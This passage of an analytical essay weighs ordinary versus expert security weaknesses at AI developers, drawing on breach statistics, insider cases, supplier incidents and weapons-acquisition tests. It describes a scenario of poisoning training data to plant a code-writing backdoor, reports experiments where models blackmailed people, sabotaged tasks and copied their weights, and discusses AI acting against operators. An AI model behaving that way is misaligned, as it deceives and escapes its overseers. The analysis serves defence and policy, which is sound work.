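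OpenAI's documents have a similar division. In May 2026 the company published an account of how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The accompanying *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risk into tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It covers incident response and the company's own security in separate parts, with about two pages on security. OpenAI therefore addresses ordinary security, but the tiers classify dangers by what a model might do.

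The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Roughly 26 pages examine whether models can act covertly and whether they have harmful tendencies. About ten more consider whether safeguards would limit the harm, and an appendix describes monitoring. The entry there on the security of model weights takes less than a page. A section on misalignment should spend most of its space on how models behave, and the page counts reflect analytical effort rather than spending.

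### RAND's security levels and the problem of tampering

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024, is organised around attackers instead. It lists ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into classes and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. Anthropic uses this scale for its thresholds on novel weapons and automated research. It thinks both would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest level.

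Rating security by the attackers it can stop makes ordinary weaknesses harder to neglect. A state intelligence service may have zero-day exploits, but it will not waste one on a company that leaves a contractor's login unprotected. A developer that wants to withstand such a service therefore has to fix ordinary weaknesses first, or its more advanced defences will achieve little.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that RAND's framework is about keeping model weights secret, and that nothing equivalent exists for preventing people from tampering with a model. In their fictional example, Chinese spies use deceptive emails to obtain the credentials of several engineers at an AI company. They use these to learn how the company filters its training data, then fill public code repositories with malicious material that will pass the filters. The company trains a coding assistant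 on this material, and the assistant writes subtle flaws into American software, which the spies exploit to enter banks, military systems and power networks.

The break-in is an ordinary step, while working out the filters and designing material to defeat them take expertise. No step has to be beyond human ability. Banerjee and Aarne consider it already feasible to plant basic backdoors of this kind, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and a backdoor that works in an experiment may not survive a leading company's checks. Still, the scenario shows how a stolen password could lead to national-scale damage without anyone stealing the model.

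### Insiders, human and artificial

The people best placed to steal or tamper with a model often already have permission to use it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose what companies should tell regulators about models they use in-house, sometimes for months before release. They consider two sources of harm, rogue insiders and misbehaving AI, and ask whether each has the means, motive and opportunity. They find concern about both in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes measures for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

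Their summary table lists ten kinds of evidence about human insiders. Three concern the model, such as whether it gives more help with weapons than public models do. The other seven concern the company: staff vetting, past security violations, figures on employees flagged as risks, who has access, monitoring, barriers to misuse, and defences against manipulation. The table also lists twelve kinds of evidence about misbehaving AI, but only four of these concern what the company lets the AI do and how it checks the AI.

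Delaney and colleagues concede that leading developers cannot yet defend themselves against the most sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. They still want companies to report on their defences. This seems right, since a regulator who learns that 300 people can access the model weights can ask why it isn't 30, even if a determined spy could succeed in either case. They recommend keeping this part of the report confidential because the details could help a thief, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to notice a weak answer.

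*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an insider to AI systems. It addresses US government agencies and their contractors, some of which now run AI models on classified networks. Under the definition it takes from official guidance, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, on purpose or by mistake. An AI model can fit this description, but many of the government's rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover it.

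In experiments, models have tried to blackmail people, sabotage tasks and copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not do the same in real use. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and having a procedure for withdrawing its access, much as agencies vet and monitor employees with security clearances.

Calling the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people goes too far. An agency can run the same test on a model thousands of times, which it cannot do with an analyst. But a thousand copies of a model may share one hidden fault, whereas a thousand analysts are unlikely to all be spies for the same country. The comparison is still useful for deciding on safeguards, because it draws attention to access that people have granted and can take away. Granted access was also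 how the AI got its start in four of the six takeover scenarios.

### Weaknesses without a trigger

The safeguards in the working documents are therefore much less tilted towards novel capabilities than the scenarios are, but the triggers for those safeguards are still strongly tilted that way. A company could move its data labelling to a cheaper supplier with poor password rules and lose half its security staff in the same month without crossing a capability threshold, because its models could do nothing they could not do before. Suppliers can be a serious security risk in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 contractors at labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work.

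Other rules partly fill the gap. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, including any noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or one day if people could soon be killed or badly hurt. But a weakness that arises just after one risk report may last until the next, and developers file incident reports too late to prevent the incidents.

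Companies still have good reasons to keep capability thresholds. A company can test what a model can do before releasing it, but has no comparable test for whether an employee will accept a bribe next year. Capability also limits the size of the possible harm. Somebody who steals a model that is useless for making weapons has not come much closer to killing a million people. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, capability is a large part of the hazard, and poor security matters less when the hazard is small. The strongest security is expensive and slows research, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most dangerous models.

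This case depends on companies measuring capability accurately and early enough. Anthropic revised its test for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on what a model cannot do are the most likely to weaken over time. The argument that models are safe because none has yet crossed a threshold is of this kind.

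Some safeguards also take longer to build than others. On 18 August, Axios reported OpenAI's view that Astra might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI confirmed it two weeks later. Two weeks may be enough to restrict who can use a model, but it is hardly enough to vet a workforce, replace a supplier or reorganise access to a company's servers. That work has to begin well before a model reaches the threshold.

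Some triggers already depend on more than capability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends on access and reliance. Delaney and colleagues propose going further for internal systems riskier than anything the developer has released. The company would have to explain within 14 days why using such a system is still acceptably safe after either a serious, unexpected security incident or an increase in opportunity alone, such as letting a model change production code without human review.

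## What records of computer breaches show

A company that neglects supplier and password security until a model crosses a capability threshold is relying on nobody exploiting those gaps first. Security firms' yearly counts of how attackers got into systems offer a rough test of that assumption. In two of the best-known counts for 2025, the most common way in was a software flaw, but the headline figures don't show how often the flaw was an ordinary weakness.

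### From a breach report to a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases. One of the largest recent sets of computer breaches is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached somebody unauthorised. Attackers first got into the network by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials in 13%.

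These percentages leave out errors, such as a file sent to the wrong person, and misuse of access by employees. That removes roughly 2,600 of the 22,624 breaches. If none of those began with a software flaw, the share of all breaches that did is

0.31 × 20,023 ÷ 22,624 ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

Each figure is a fair base rate for its own set, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly gives the 31% as a share of "all breaches".

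Treating the 31% share as a forecast is a worse mistake, because it measures how often breaches start with a software flaw, not how likely a breach is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of companies suffer a breach in a given year. A company's chance of a breach that starts with a software flaw is then 0.02 × 0.31, or about 0.6%. The actual breach rate has to come from another source, because Verizon's records contain only organisations whose defences failed and whose failure came to light.

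The rate also varies by industry. Verizon found that attackers got in through software flaws in 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare. It gives no separate figure for AI developers, so anyone applying these numbers to an AI developer has to guess which industry it most resembles.

### Why the counts disagree

The share of exploits is almost identical in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report on the break-ins that this arm of Google Cloud investigated in 2025. The figures for credentials differ much more. Mandiant traced 9% of its cases to stolen credentials, while Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, attributed 65% of initial access to identity-based techniques in its 2026 report.

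| | Verizon | Mandiant | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Over 22,000 breaches from many contributors | Its own investigations | Its own investigations |
| Software exploits | 31% | 32% | Outside the 65% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | Part of the 65% |
| Tricks on people | Phishing 16%, pretexting 6% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% | Part of the 65% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in labels. Unit 42's category includes phishing and similar tricks as well as logins with stolen passwords. Adding up the nearest equivalents gives 13 + 16 + 6 = 35% for Verizon and 9 + 11 + 6 = 26% for Mandiant, or 32% with the 6% of cases that Mandiant traced to insiders. These sums are on the high side, since some phishing emails deliver malicious software and never ask for a password.

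Differences between the firms' clients may explain much of the remaining gap. Of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated, 68% began with voice phishing (23%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) or insiders (14%), and only 6% began with exploits. So a firm that mostly investigated cloud break-ins could report a figure like Unit 42's even if it used Mandiant's definitions. This does not establish that Unit 42's cases were mostly of that kind.

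The figures also change if one counts the whole attack and not just its first step. If an attacker talks an employee out of a password and then logs in with it, the first step is the conversation, but the attack also involves credential abuse. Verizon finds credential abuse as the first step in 13% of breaches and at some point in 39%. The 39% is more relevant to deciding whether internal systems should also require a second proof of identity.

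Verizon also changed its method by listing pretexting as a separate category. In pretexting, an attacker invents a situation and talks the victim through it, often by phone. Credential abuse fell from 22% of initial access in the previous year's report to 13%, but it would have been 16% without the new category, so the change accounts for about three points of the nine-point fall. That effect is much larger than Verizon's margin of sampling error for breaches, which it gives as at most 0.9 points.

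According to Verizon's press release, exploits overtook stolen credentials as a means of initial access for the first time in the report's 19 years. The comparison probably doesn't go back that far, because Verizon writes in the report that it has tracked initial access "for a few years now". Exploits rose from 20% to 31% in Verizon's data in a year. That is a large increase, but it brings Verizon's data into line with Mandiant's, where exploits have ranked first for six years in a row.

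The share of breaches involving third parties also depends on how they are defined. Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, whereas Mandiant lists a compromised third party as the first step in only 5%. Verizon's count includes flaws in software the victim bought from others, and most exploits are of this kind. If all exploits were, suppliers who lost their customers' data or whose connections let an attacker in would account for only about 16% of breaches. The 48% is therefore a reasonable measure of how much organisations depend on others but a poor one of how often suppliers were careless.

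### Old flaws and new ones

Grading the exploits requires knowing how many victims could have installed a patch in time. No one has published that number for the 31% or the 32%, so it has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

Organisations are slow to patch flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of such flaws. In 2025, the organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Part of the reason is that they had more to fix: the median organisation had 16 of these flaws, up from 11. There also seems to be a limit to how fast organisations can patch, since in each of the four years Verizon compared, between 60% and 70% of the flaws were still open a week after detection.

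Attackers take advantage of the delay. Over a recent twelve-month period, they tried to exploit 991 of the flaws on CISA's list, and they tried nearly half of these almost every day. Four-fifths of the flaws attacked almost daily had entered the public catalogue before 2024. These are counts of attempts, though, and attempts on old flaws often fail, as they did in the FortiGate campaign when the targets had installed the patches.

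The evidence for new flaws comes mainly from Google. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of breaches, but a single zero-day in a popular product can let an attacker into many organisations at once. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers first used them.

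The SAP and Microsoft flaws didn't remain zero-days for long. Google's analysts saw evidence that at least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch came out in April 2025, and six more groups exploited it afterwards. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before its patch, and another three followed. The same flaw should therefore be graded differently for victims breached before the patch and those breached after it.

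The most alarming number in this area is the mean time to exploit, the average gap between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation. Mandiant estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that on average exploitation began a week before there was a patch. The figure had been 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It is tempting to conclude that patching has become pointless. But a few extreme cases can drag a mean a long way. Imagine ten flaws, nine of which attackers first exploit ten days after the patch and one of which they exploit 160 days before it. The mean is

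(9 × 10 − 160) ÷ 10 = −7 days,

although the patch came first in nine cases out of ten. The real distribution is surely less lopsided than this. Verizon reports that attackers used 29% of known exploited flaws before public disclosure, which leaves about 70% that they first used afterwards. Patching still works against those, provided it happens quickly, and ten days is a good deal shorter than 43.

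### Three large breaches and an act of sabotage

In percentages of breaches, a stolen mailing list counts as much as a national emergency. A threat model for catastrophes therefore needs evidence on whether the most damaging attacks also start from ordinary weaknesses.

In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted some of Colonial Pipeline's business computers and demanded a ransom. As a precaution, the company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, for about five days. It had no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. They had entered through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but had never closed. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that the account required only a password. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attackers got in by ordinary means, and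 the public was harmed largely because so much of the country relied on one company.

Change Healthcare, which processed claims and payments for a large part of American medicine, suffered a similar attack in February 2024. Criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that, again, required no second proof of identity. They spent nine days inside before encrypting the company's systems, and pharmacies and hospitals struggled for weeks to get claims processed. UnitedHealth, the parent company, paid a $22 million ransom and put the cost of the attack that year at about $3 billion. It later estimated that the breach affected roughly 190 million people. The cost is well above the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe, though that law covers only AI and counts only property loss or damage, which may not include lost business.

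Microsoft's email breach of 2023 is harder to classify. Hackers linked to China read the mail of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, by forging the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. They signed the tokens with a cryptographic key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, but which also worked for business accounts because of a flaw in Microsoft's systems. Exploiting this combination took expertise, but Microsoft had also failed to retire the key in 2021 as planned. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, and had no automatic system to replace them or to warn staff about old ones.

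The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". That judgement applies more to the old key than to the forgery. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers obtained the key, so that step cannot be assessed. The State Department, using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

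The computer worm Stuxnet is the clearest case of an attack that ordinary steps could not have achieved. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most analysts believe the United States and Israel built it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm was designed to travel on USB sticks. It exploited four zero-days in Windows and used digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies to make parts of itself look legitimate. When it reached the Siemens controllers it was built to target, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

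Even Stuxnet used ordinary weaknesses, including a password built into Siemens software and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008. Removing these would probably have slowed the worm, whereas removing the zero-days and its builders' detailed knowledge of the centrifuges would have stopped it. By contrast, the attackers who breached Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare got in through systems that didn't require a second proof of identity, and requiring one would probably have blocked that route.

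The attackers' aims help explain the difference. A ransomware gang can make money from almost any company, so if one is well defended, the gang can try another. Whoever built Stuxnet needed to damage one plant and was prepared to spend years getting to it.

### How much of the record is ordinary

Mandiant's list is easier to grade because its categories add up to 100%. About 40% of its cases began with stolen credentials, phishing by email or phone, malicious or compromised websites, or insiders. Standard defenses exist for each of these, though they don't always work. Another 28% began with access that a different group had already gained, with a third party, or in some other way. Mandiant's "other" category includes password guessing, which is ordinary, but also tampering with software before it reaches the customer, which may not be. The remaining 32% began with exploits.

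| First step | Share of cases | Ordinary, low estimate | Ordinary, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, phishing, websites, insiders | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Earlier break-ins, third parties, other | 28% | 14% | 28% |
| Software exploits | 32% | 8% | 23% |
| Total | 100% | 62% | 91% |

The low estimate counts half of the unclear group and a quarter of the exploits as ordinary. Both fractions are judgements, and the second is deliberately low because the flaws Mandiant saw most often began as zero-days, each of which may account for many victims. The high estimate counts the whole unclear group as ordinary. It also assumes that about 71% of exploit breaches came after disclosure, the same share as for exploited flaws. This probably overstates the ordinary share, since some victims were breached within days of a patch. Ordinary first steps therefore make up somewhere between 60% and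 90% of the record. Verizon's data would not change the range much, because its share of exploits is nearly the same.

No case needs a beyond-human step. It could hardly be otherwise, since people carried out these attacks, with AI as at most an assistant.

The range covers only first steps, and an attack that begins with an expert step often continues with ordinary ones. Mandiant describes a group of suspected Chinese spies that exploited security appliances at the edge of a network, which standard monitoring tools don't cover. Once inside, the group searched for passwords that staff had left in plain text, and in one case copied a backup of the system that stored privileged credentials. Better handling of passwords would have limited what the group could reach, though it would not have kept them out. So the share of breaches in which an ordinary safeguard could have prevented or reduced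 the harm is probably higher than the share that began with an ordinary step.

The lower end of the range is the safer assumption about an attacker's first step against a leading AI developer. Most of the attackers in these records are criminals after money, and they seldom need a zero-day. TechInformed reports that Google tied only nine of the zero-days it counted in 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. A state that wants the weights of one particular model can't settle for an easier victim, so it is more like the builders of Stuxnet than like DarkSide.

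## What records of insiders, suppliers and purchases show

A state that wants a particular model can recruit one of the developer's employees, get an agent hired, or go through a supplier instead of breaking in. Breach statistics are a poor guide to these routes, since Verizon's figures largely miss dishonest employees and don't clearly show the part suppliers play. They also don't cover someone who buys dangerous material with a false licence, because no network is breached. The evidence comes from court cases, news reports and undercover tests, which can show that a weakness exists but seldom how common it is.

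### People with legitimate access

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence in 2011 and found that this evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

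If the FBI is right, the attacker's job gave him the spores, the equipment and decades of practice. Getting access was an ordinary step, since his employer had granted it, but preparing the spores took expertise. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who read his medical records concluded in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. Early in the investigation, he helped the FBI analyse the powder. The FBI estimated the damage at more than $1 billion in one document, which is around California's financial threshold for a catastrophe, though the five deaths are far below the state's threshold for deaths.

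Insiders are also often involved in thefts from nuclear sites, where security is much stricter. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody noticed the material go missing, which Bunn and Sagan think also points to insiders. In 1992, for instance, Russian police caught an engineer with about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium only because he was travelling with acquaintances suspected of stealing batteries. His employer had not noticed that the uranium was missing.

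Bunn and Sagan list ten mistakes that organisations make. Managers rely too much on background checks, expect colleagues to recognise and report warning signs, and assume that staff follow the security rules. Many managers also believe that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. These mistakes are not specific to uranium. The committee in *AI 2027* makes something like the second mistake when it disregards the memo about Agent-4.

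The share of nuclear thefts committed by insiders does not carry over easily to AI companies. Only about 20 nuclear thefts are well documented, and insiders are bound to make up a large share of the thieves because fences and armed guards keep most outsiders away. A company with weaker outer defences would probably lose more to outsiders, but as it improves those defences, insiders should account for a growing share of the remaining thefts.

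### Remote workers under false names

Vetting is harder still when the employer never meets the employee. North Korea has placed thousands of technical workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for its government. In one scheme, workers used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies, and brought in over $17 million. An Arizona woman kept the companies' laptops in her home to make the workers appear to be in the United States, and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, about three times as many as the year before.

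KnowBe4, a firm that trains staff to recognise online deception, hired one of these workers in 2024. It held four video interviews, contacted references and ran a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The application photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The firm's security team cut off the new laptop about 25 minutes after the first suspicious activity, and KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

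A background check can confirm that a person exists and has no criminal record, but not that the applicant is that person. This ordinary weakness is cheap to fix. Meeting each new employee once and comparing their face with an identity document would probably have exposed many of these frauds.

KnowBe4 detected its North Korean worker unusually quickly. Mandiant found that the median North Korean worker in its cases went undetected for 122 days, compared with a median of 11 days for all the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The spies in *AI 2027* need less than two hours to copy Agent-2. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes getting a spy hired, and a spy with four months inside a company would have plenty of time to find out who has access to the weights.

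Most of these workers appear to have done their jobs and sent the wages home, so the number of placements is a poor measure of how much spying took place. But US prosecutors say that in 2024 someone in one of these schemes accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

### Suppliers and staff of AI companies

The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems. The forum members with the contractor's login were nevertheless using it on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They also had to find out where the model was. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from a second supplier, the AI training start-up Mercor. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already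 Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) calls the group's techniques ordinary and well known.

The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it copied the weights. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, says Anthropic reported that it had revoked the group's access.

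The forum members were still using Mythos two weeks after the announcement, when Bloomberg first reported their access. Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report", which suggests that it had not discovered the problem on its own. By all accounts the group chose not to use the model for cyberattacks, but no safeguard would have stopped a criminal gang with the same login from doing so.

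Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems in October is harder to assess because the two companies describe it so differently. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral, a security start-up, a few months earlier. Cathedral says its AI agents found a way in in less than 12 hours. They got in through software that Anthropic had bought from other firms for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

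Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of these systems, but says it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. The hours and the days could both be right if Cathedral counted only from when it turned to the suppliers. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

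凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems held some business contacts and basic user-account records. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Both companies have an interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation for caution to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the problem was significant and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

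Cathedral presents the entry as proof that weaknesses in everyday business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. However, this ordinary software may have had unusual flaws. Neither company has named them, and Anthropic switched the products off until the suppliers confirmed a fix. If no patch existed beforehand, finding the flaws took expertise, though Anthropic could still have limited how much each product could access.

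The third case concerns an employee. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder that OpenAI found on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone put it there. Meetings in the room often dealt with confidential research and strategy. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, he had no authority to enter the room, and a camera that OpenAI installed after finding the device filmed him checking behind the television.

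The engineer is charged only with intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) reports that his trial is set for January. When the judge granted bail in November, he said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The recorder may have captured two days of meetings, but there is no public evidence that anyone listened to the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

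Anthropic's 2024 list of controls includes sweeps for surveillance devices. The table above lists these sweeps as a defence against expert steps, but the OpenAI case is a reason to reconsider that classification, because anyone with a staff pass and a small recorder could do what the complaint describes.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, got further. The US Department of Justice announced his indictment in March 2024 for moving trade secrets from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files, which concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, would help a competitor train its own models but are not themselves a model.

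No one is reported to have obtained model weights in these four cases. Anthropic's account of Cathedral's failed attempts is mild evidence that developers' core systems are better protected than their suppliers and offices. But none of the four cases is known to have involved a determined attempt to steal the weights, and a thief can misuse a model without them, as the forum members found.

### Buying dangerous things

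Some routes to catastrophe require a physical material that a person may be able to order. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this three times with radioactive materials that could be used in a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads contamination.

In 2007, GAO investigators set up two sham companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators withdrew the other application, to Maryland, after state officials said they would inspect the premises. In tests GAO published in 2016, regulators turned down two of three sham companies, but the third got a licence and used it to get sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity. By 2022, GAO had also used forged licences to order material from two sellers. Both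 shipped it, and the investigators refused it on delivery.

These are ordinary weaknesses in checking customers. Officials reviewed the paperwork but did not look hard enough at the business, or sellers did not confirm with the regulator that a licence was genuine. But the prospect of a visit ended one attempt, and closer scrutiny ended two more. Five applications and two purchases are far too few to estimate how often a real criminal would succeed. GAO's staff also had no reason to fear arrest, which probably made them bolder than most criminals would be.

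The protein factory in *AGI Ruin* begins with an emailed order for DNA, so it too depends on a supplier agreeing to fill it. Many suppliers compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2006 the Guardian newspaper bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a private address. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a larger test in 2024. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of a past pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, disguising the orders in simple ways, and 36 suppliers sent them.

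People in the industry fairly criticised the headline number because the orders came in the name of a genuine biosecurity organisation, which gave a supplier that checked the customer some reason to be reassured. But the organisation did no laboratory work, so a supplier that asked why it wanted the fragments might have become suspicious. No US law required suppliers to screen orders at the time, so a supplier that paid for careful checks could lose customers to one that did not.

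AI offers a newer way to get past the screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of 72 proteins of concern in ways meant to preserve their structure and probable function. They ran more than 70,000 of these variants through four screening programs. Many got through, and one program missed most of them. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's makers about the problem and helped them develop a patch. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

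Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't establish how many would have been harmful. It does identify a real gap that AI opened, and shows that an ordinary software update closed most of it. Missing 3% can still matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each of 20 variants had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

In practice, nearly all of that customer's other orders would have raised an alarm. A supplier that investigates the first alarm, rather than only cancelling the order, can stop the customer from making another 19 attempts.

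Suppliers in the MIT test shipped disguised fragments that did not rely on AI-designed proteins to get past them. Better detection of AI designs changes little if a supplier does not screen orders properly. But AI designs will be a larger part of the remaining problem once suppliers do, so the makers of screening software were right to improve detection without waiting for that.

### Aum Shinrikyo

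A group can obtain a material and still fail to use it successfully. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. From 1990 it tried repeatedly to make and release biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. Later analysis showed that the anthrax bacteria in one release were a strain used in animal vaccines.

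The group had more success with chemical weapons. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. But the attacks fell far short of the group's plans. It spent millions of dollars on a plant to make sarin by the ton, but the plant never worked properly, and its members used a poor-quality batch in the subway attack.

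Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation, and Aum worked for years with little interference, so law enforcement does not explain its failures. A 2011 study of the group by Richard Danzig and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, put much more weight on practical knowledge. Skills learned on the job are hard to get from a document, and Aum's leaders picked people for loyalty as well as expertise. The study also found chemical weapons easier to develop than biological ones.

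Aum is a single case from three decades ago, and later groups may not face the same difficulties. Much more biological information and equipment is now on sale, and an AI assistant might supply some of the practical advice that Aum lacked, although a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant benefit for novices. Still, if the FBI identified the right man in the anthrax letters case, one experienced scientist with a laboratory did what Aum, a wealthy organisation with several trained members, could not.

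### Where access is the limit and where skill is

An attacker's chance of success is the chance of getting access multiplied by the chance of then having the skill to use it. A route is limited mainly by whichever factor is smaller. The table gives a judgement for each route, based on a handful of cases.

| Route | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing a restricted model | Access | The forum members needed a login and a good guess |
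| Stealing model weights | Access | No known theft in the cases above; running a stolen model needs computers but no rare skill |
| Spreading radioactive contamination | Access | GAO's sham companies and forged licences |
| Building a nuclear explosive | Access to material, then skill | Insiders took part in every well-understood theft |
| Chemical weapons | Skill, especially for large quantities | Aum killed people but could not produce on the scale it wanted |
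| Biological weapons | Skill | Aum failed; the anthrax letters probably came from an expert |
| An AI acting against its operators | Access, which the operators grant | Four of the six takeover scenarios |

A dirty bomb, which is limited by access to radioactive material, might cost billions of dollars to clean up, but most specialists expect its radiation to kill few people. A biological weapon could in principle kill millions, but the main obstacle to making one has been skill. There is therefore better evidence that ordinary weaknesses in purchasing controls could lead to a catastrophe as California defines it than to one that kills millions.

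Purchase checks still matter for biology. In a hypothetical case, a group has a 50% chance of obtaining the materials it needs and a 1% chance of being able to use them, so its chance of success is 0.5%. Checks that halve the chance of access reduce that to 0.25%. If AI assistance raises the chance of being able to use the materials to 10%, the chance of success becomes 5%, and the same checks reduce it to 2.5%, a reduction ten times as large. Stopping strangers from buying the materials therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at supplying skill.

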